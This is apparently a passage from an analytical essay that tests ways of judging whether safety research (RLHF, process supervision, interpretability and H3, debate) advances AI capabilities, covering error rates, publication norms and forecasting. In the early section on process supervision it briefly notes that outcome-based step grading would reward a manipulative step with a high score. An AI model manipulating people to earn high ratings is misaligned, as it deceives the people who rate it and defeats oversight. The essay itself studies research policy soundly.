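Researchers still use step-level graders, but they have looked for ways to avoid paying people to label steps. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies such graders to maths problems with images, describes a common substitute. A model completes a partly finished solution many times, and the last step of the partial solution is scored by the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several methods that derive step labels from outcomes, including one that trains the step-level grader directly on rewards for final answers. It gets its own labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a grader for proofs in ordinary language, which may have no final answer to compare.

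Labels estimated from outcomes keep the performance benefit of process supervision, since they identify where a solution went wrong. But much of its appeal for safety is lost, because a step can score well without any person understanding or approving it. In a task where manipulation tends to produce good ratings, a manipulative step would get a high score.

The safety idea has partly developed into a separate approach, which has little to do with getting more maths problems right. *Thoughts on process based supervision*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces the idea through Stuhlmüller and Byun and the writer Holden Karnofsky, who credited it mainly to Christiano. A January 2025 update notes that people now also call it MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards the system only for an overseer's opinion of its current action, though the overseer may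 think far ahead.

Process supervision therefore contributed nothing directly to R1-Zero's reasoning, and human step labels like those OpenAI collected probably play a minor part in current systems. That second estimate is shaky because companies that sell closed models publish little about how they reward reasoning. Some may well use step-level graders for long proofs or agent tasks, where a single check at the end gives little information about what went wrong.

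### Scoring the verdicts

To score a test, one has to know whether the technique advanced capabilities. For process supervision the answer changes with the yardstick.

| Yardstick | Did process supervision advance capabilities? | Was a warning in May 2023 right? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among solutions, as in OpenAI's paper | Yes | Yes |
| Training R1-Zero to reason | No direct contribution | Looks like a false alarm |
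| Training closed models | Unknown | Unknown |
| The pace of the whole field | Unknown, probably a small effect | Unknown |

The first row is a poor check on paired measurements, because the warning and the evidence that it was right came from the same results. The second row is independent of the warning, but it covers only one company's model. DeepSeek also knew about process supervision and tried it, so the work may have taken up some of the company's time or taught it something about rewards. Neither effect would appear in a description of the finished method. OpenAI's results could also have had an indirect effect, by persuading other laboratories to invest more in mathematical reasoning.

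Even a firm answer would be hard to score, because none of the tests gives a probability. Suppose a reviewer in May 2023 had thought there was a 40% chance that step-level grading would become central to training reasoning models. A warning would have been sensible at those odds, even though what it warned of would probably not happen. Only a record of many such forecasts could show whether 40% was about right.

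The verdict also depends on how well a different training method turned out to work. Process supervision became less common in maths and code because training on final answers was cheaper and worked better there, and nobody judging OpenAI's paper in 2023 had seen that method demonstrated at R1's scale. If final answers had proved too sparse a signal for training, companies might have bought millions of step labels, and the same warning, based on the same evidence, would now look prescient. It may still come to look that way, because researchers who want models to write long proofs are still working on the problem.

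## Whether the tests tell risky research from harmless research

The table shows each test's verdict on the three techniques, based only on what people knew when OpenAI adopted RLHF and when Anthropic and OpenAI published the other two. "Flagged" means the test gives a reason to hold back, and "cleared" means it gives none. A dagger (†) marks a test that nobody had proposed by the relevant date.

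| Test | RLHF, January 2022 | Constitutional AI, December 2022 | Process supervision, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure by default | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Sorting by kind | Cleared † | Cleared † | Cleared |
| Differential progress | Flagged, unless it speeds up the slowest safety work | No verdict | No verdict |
| X-Risk Sheet | Flagged † | Flagged, if the authors consider cheaper labels | Flagged |
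| Paired measurements | Flagged †, if following instructions counts as a capability | Cleared | Flagged |
| Capabilities correlation | No verdict † | No verdict † | No verdict † |

The X-Risk Sheet does well here, flagging all three techniques. But MIRI's rule also flags all three, and it would flag a harmless theorem too. People argue about these techniques because so many developers used them or built on them, so a rule that flags everything would be right about all three. Anthropic's categories have the opposite problem, since they clear almost any project that aims at alignment. To find out whether a test can tell risky research from harmless research, evaluators also have to try it on research that had little effect on capabilities.

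### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

Mechanistic interpretability is a useful comparison because people disagree about whether it is risky or harmless. In a 2022 study, Anthropic researchers argued that induction heads explain most of a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

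Most of the tests would have raised little concern. The study counts as alignment science under Anthropic's categories. Paired measurements would have shown no externality, because the researchers examined models without improving them. Question 10 of the X-Risk Sheet could have led them to mention that others might use their findings to design better networks, but only if they had thought of that possibility.

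Some people did use the findings in this way. In December 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues presented H3, a network layer meant to replace attention, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times the computation. State space models avoid this by carrying a running summary through the text, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested them on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model has to recall the symbol that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it might be given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and have to answer "2". Older state space models did badly on both, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to remember tokens and compare them.

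They credit the Anthropic study with the idea that these tasks underlie what transformers can do. But they trace associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and say that linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation, loosely inspired the layer itself. So the interpretability research helped them decide what the new layer should be able to do, but they took much of its construction from other work.

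The results also give a rough idea of how much the insight helped. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The perplexities are for models with about 125 million parameters, and the induction scores are for smaller two-layer models.

| Design | Induction task | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
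| H3 | 100% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 | |

H3 beats the older design by three points without attention layers and comes close to the transformer. When both designs include two attention layers, H3's lead shrinks to 0.2 points, and both hybrids beat the transformer. The older design had failed the induction task almost completely, but the attention layers presumably supply the missing ability. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore doesn't seem to depend on what Fu and colleagues learned from interpretability. This is one comparison on small models, but it suggests that the interpretability work had a small counterfactual effect on the hybrid, the version that they scaled up to 2.7 billion parameters.

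Interpretability also influenced Hyena. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) took the induction and recall tasks from interpretability research, added harder ones and used them to identify three properties of attention worth reproducing. They also built on H3. With 335 million parameters, Hyena predicted text as well as a transformer while using 20% less computation in training. If developers quadruple their training computation every year, that saving equals about two months of growth. However, the largest language model they tested had fewer than a billion parameters, so the saving may not carry over to the largest models.

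*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, argued that the two papers would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, because this kind of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. But the example made the post's author take the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously. One commenter knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model.

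That comment is a few years old. *Zoology* (2023), a later paper on improving recall in efficient language models, cites H3, Hyena and the induction heads study. Companies such as AI21 Labs and IBM have since released models that mix attention with state space layers, though it's unclear how much H3 influenced them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits close study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models, but it counts informal analysis as interpretability, and few people would have submitted such analysis to a safety test.

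The worry about H3 helped prompt a 2023 post by the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability. They described three ways in which it could advance capabilities:

1. A change that makes a network easier to understand could also make it perform better. They knew of no example.
2. A finding could motivate someone else's design. They cited two papers, and said that the authors had confirmed the influence of the induction heads work.
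3. Interpretability tools could help developers see what a network has learned, and so improve it faster.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought better interpretability tools would probably be more useful for both alignment and capabilities. Interpretability may therefore have had little effect on capabilities so far only because it doesn't work very well yet. If so, a test that correctly rated the field's early papers harmless could be badly wrong about a later one.

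Hobbhahn and Chan recommended judging each project separately. They considered fundamental insights the riskiest and methods for detecting a particular concept less risky, and saw very little risk in finding one more circuit (a group of components that performs a particular function). These distinctions are finer than Anthropic's categories and would probably have flagged the induction heads study, but Hobbhahn and Chan already knew what had followed from that study. The five researchers they consulted disagreed widely. One, Richard, favoured publishing almost everything. Soares would have preferred a large community that shared its results only internally and promised not to use them for capabilities.

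### Debate, anomaly detection and logical induction

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In a small experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The classifier did much better than it did with randomly chosen pixels. An ordinary classifier that sees the whole picture does even better, so the method would have passed a test based on paired measurements. The X-Risk Sheet would have flagged it as risky, because the sheet lists reasoning among its general goals and because cognitive ability probably predicts how well people debate. Nobody has shown that debate made a leading model much more capable.

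Outlier exposure, a method for anomaly detection, is a good example. Its inventors judged it harmless on their own assessment sheet, with some hindsight. Paired measurements would support that judgment as long as the classifier stays equally accurate. The correlation with capabilities could be misleading here, because anomaly detection tends to improve with classifier accuracy, whatever the side effects of outlier exposure.

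Logical induction was published in 2016. Two years later, machine learning researchers weren't using it, and MIRI said it wasn't meant for them to use. Paired measurements can't assess it, because it is a theory with no trained model to measure. Someone who read the X-Risk Sheet literally would tick "reasoning" and flag it as risky.

| Test | Induction heads | Debate | Outlier exposure | Logical induction |
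|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure by default | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Sorting by kind | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Differential progress | No verdict | Probably cleared | Cleared | No verdict |
| X-Risk Sheet | Weakly flagged | Flagged | Cleared | Flagged, if read literally |
| Paired measurements | Cleared | Cleared | Probably cleared | No verdict |
| Capabilities correlation | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

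Paired measurements perform best, flagging two of the three prominent techniques and none of the four comparison cases. This is still weak evidence, because a test that flagged two of the seven cases at random would have a one in seven chance of flagging only prominent techniques. Anyone applying the tests today also knows how the cases turned out, and several verdicts could have gone the other way.

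Paired measurements seem least reliable when a project affects capabilities through what other people do later. They cleared both constitutional AI, despite its cheaper feedback, and the induction heads study, which changed no model itself but influenced the design of other models. The X-Risk Sheet is better at identifying such possible effects, but it also flagged debate and logical induction.

### False alarms and misses

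A false alarm occurs when a test flags research that turns out to have no large capability externality, and a miss occurs when it clears research that turns out to have one. How often each error occurs depends on the test and on how common large externalities are.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 alignment projects have a large externality, and that a fairly accurate test flags 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The test flags 16 risky projects and 98 harmless ones. Only 14% of its flags are right, so a researcher whose project is flagged can still reasonably think that it is harmless. The test also clears 886 projects, four of which are risky.

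The next table keeps the test the same and changes only how common large externalities are.

| Share of projects with a large externality | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 89% |

The test will look much better on a set of cases in which half are notorious than it does in ordinary use.

Nobody knows what share of safety papers have a large externality. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024) analysed 80 papers relevant to safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. If four of them had a large externality, the share would be 5%, and about 70% of the test's flags would be false alarms. The share for the whole field may well be lower, since these companies have more reason than most academics to work on methods that improve products.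 It also depends on what counts as large, which H3 shows can be hard to settle even when one can trace a paper's influence.

An error count also gives a small externality the same weight as a huge one. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that a few findings have most of the impact, so someone who has safely published five minor results shouldn't conclude that a major one will be safe too. Suppose nine projects each bring dangerous AI two days closer and a tenth brings it 120 days closer. A test that catches only the first nine has a hit rate of 90% but misses 120 of the 138 days of acceleration.

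### The cost of each error

A false alarm can delay safety work, and a miss can bring dangerous capabilities closer. In the example with 1,000 projects, suppose that withholding a harmless result delays adequate safety by one week, and that publishing a risky one reduces the time available for safety by nine weeks, even after allowing for any safety benefit. Withholding a flagged result then prevents an average loss of 0.14 × 9, or about 1.3 weeks, and causes an average delay of 0.86 × 1, or about 0.9 weeks. Acting on the flags therefore makes sense even though most are wrong. But if other groups would soon publish the same results, withholding might prevent only half the harm, or about 0.6 weeks. That is less than the 0.9-week delay, so publishing would be better.

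People who work on interpretability disagree about both drawbacks. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that alignment probably needs many people building on each other's work, that newcomers can't read documents shared only in small circles, and that researchers explain and check their findings more carefully when they expect to publish. A commenter on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* quoted the blogger 1a3orn, who compares interpretability tools to cars and guns, which improved through thousands of small changes by their makers and users. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone then used good tools to look inside their models.

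Another commenter admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought that publishing it had been pretty harmful, because it also inspired projects like Hyena. They preferred to recruit people through invitation-only workshops. The choice between the two positions depends partly on how one expects interpretability to succeed. If it will succeed through one big insight, a small group can keep that insight private without losing much, but they would lose far more through secrecy if the field needs a widely used set of software tools.

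False alarms can also discourage people. Neel Nanda, one of the five researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, often saw newcomers who were very worried about publishing something harmful. He thought an unmentored first project was unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental advance in capabilities. He cared more about which projects researchers choose, since work that is harmful to publish is mostly not worth doing. Stephen Casper, another of the five, made a similar point. A test is therefore most valuable if researchers can apply it before they start work, when they have the least evidence.

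Publishing flagged papers in stages could reduce the harm from false alarms. Hobbhahn and Chan describe several levels of publication, starting with a private document for a few trusted people and moving on to a forum for alignment researchers, a public paper and finally a conference. A flagged paper could start at the first level and move up if its readers see no problem. A false alarm might then delay a harmless paper by two days instead of a week. This would work only if the first readers kept the paper private, and a commenter who asked how to arrange that outside a single organisation got no good answer.

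### A fair trial

Trying the tests on famous techniques cannot show how accurate they are. A fair trial would start with papers whose effects nobody knows yet, such as every alignment paper submitted to certain conferences in one year. Different judges would apply each test and record the probability that a paper would greatly advance capabilities. The organisers would seal these estimates before the papers were published. After two years and again after five, a separate panel that hadn't seen the estimates would decide which papers had advanced capabilities.

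The panel would need to set its criteria in advance. It could count an externality as large if a leading developer reports using the method to improve general performance, or if independent researchers find that it saves at least 10% of training computation. It should also estimate how much sooner the gain came because of the paper. Even five years may be too short to judge basic theory. One commenter on the interpretability post doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help alignment more than capabilities, and expected that people would often find out only years after publication.

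The verdicts should not affect what researchers publish during the trial, because if the organisers kept flagged papers private, nobody would learn whether the flags were right. The judges could still alert someone to an extreme danger, but the organisers would have to report such cases separately.

A trial would also have to be large. If 2% of papers have a large externality, it takes 1,000 papers to find about 20. Simple accuracy would be a poor measure, since a judge who calls every paper harmless is right 98% of the time. A judge who always gives a probability of 2% would have an average squared error of only 0.0196, so a useful test has to achieve a lower error than that. Including extra papers that seem likely to matter would save effort, as long as the organisers correct for this when they calculate the share of false alarms.

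Nobody seems to have run such a trial, and Ren and colleagues collected no predictions before they measured their correlations.

The closest research is on forecasting the results of AI experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave people and models descriptions of two methods and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They collected 1,585 test pairs from conference papers. In each pair, at least one method was newer than the knowledge cut-off of the model they used, GPT-4.1, so the result could not have been in its training data. They also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it access to papers published before the cut-off.

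The trained system was right 77% of the time, while untrained models did no better than guessing. On 45 harder pairs about language models, the system got 64.4% right, and groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, got 48.9%. With only 45 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the system's lead is uncertain. The experts' result is still discouraging for tests that rely on judgement. The experts had only two options and were predicting how well a method would do what its inventors intended, which is probably easier than predicting its side effects on other people's models.

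One could also use models with old knowledge cut-offs to judge past techniques without hindsight. GPT-3.5-turbo's knowledge cut-off is September 2021, four months before InstructGPT became OpenAI's default, so in principle it could be used to judge the 2020 summarisation paper this way. But after the same training it got only 53.7% of Wen and colleagues' pairs right, so its judgement would be weak evidence.

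*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar approach on a larger scale, in which small models were trained to pick the winner from each of 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much a specific change would help, not only which option would do best. They had 2,653 experimental records from nine research settings, covering pretraining, later training and running finished models. In five settings, the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains averaged 0.51 when the model was given no past records and 0.77 when it was given records from the same setting. Across five pretraining settings, giving the model records from the other four raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

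Predictions could help with paired measurements at the start of a project, when there is nothing to measure yet. A team could describe its safety method and the model it plans to train, then ask for a predicted change in general capability. But most of the models in the study were small, and the predictions covered immediate gains, not adoption or investment. Effects also varied between settings. In one setting that already used an optimiser called Muon, a simple statistical method predicted from records of similar changes elsewhere that a variant of Muon would improve the model, but the variant made it worse. A safety method that increases capability in one developer's model may therefore not do so in another's.

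Both teams hoped that better predictions would speed up AI research by letting people use their computing power on the most promising experiments. If safety researchers could use a system to reliably identify methods that would advance capabilities, capabilities researchers could use it to find such methods too. Its developers would therefore have to consider whether releasing it would itself advance capabilities.
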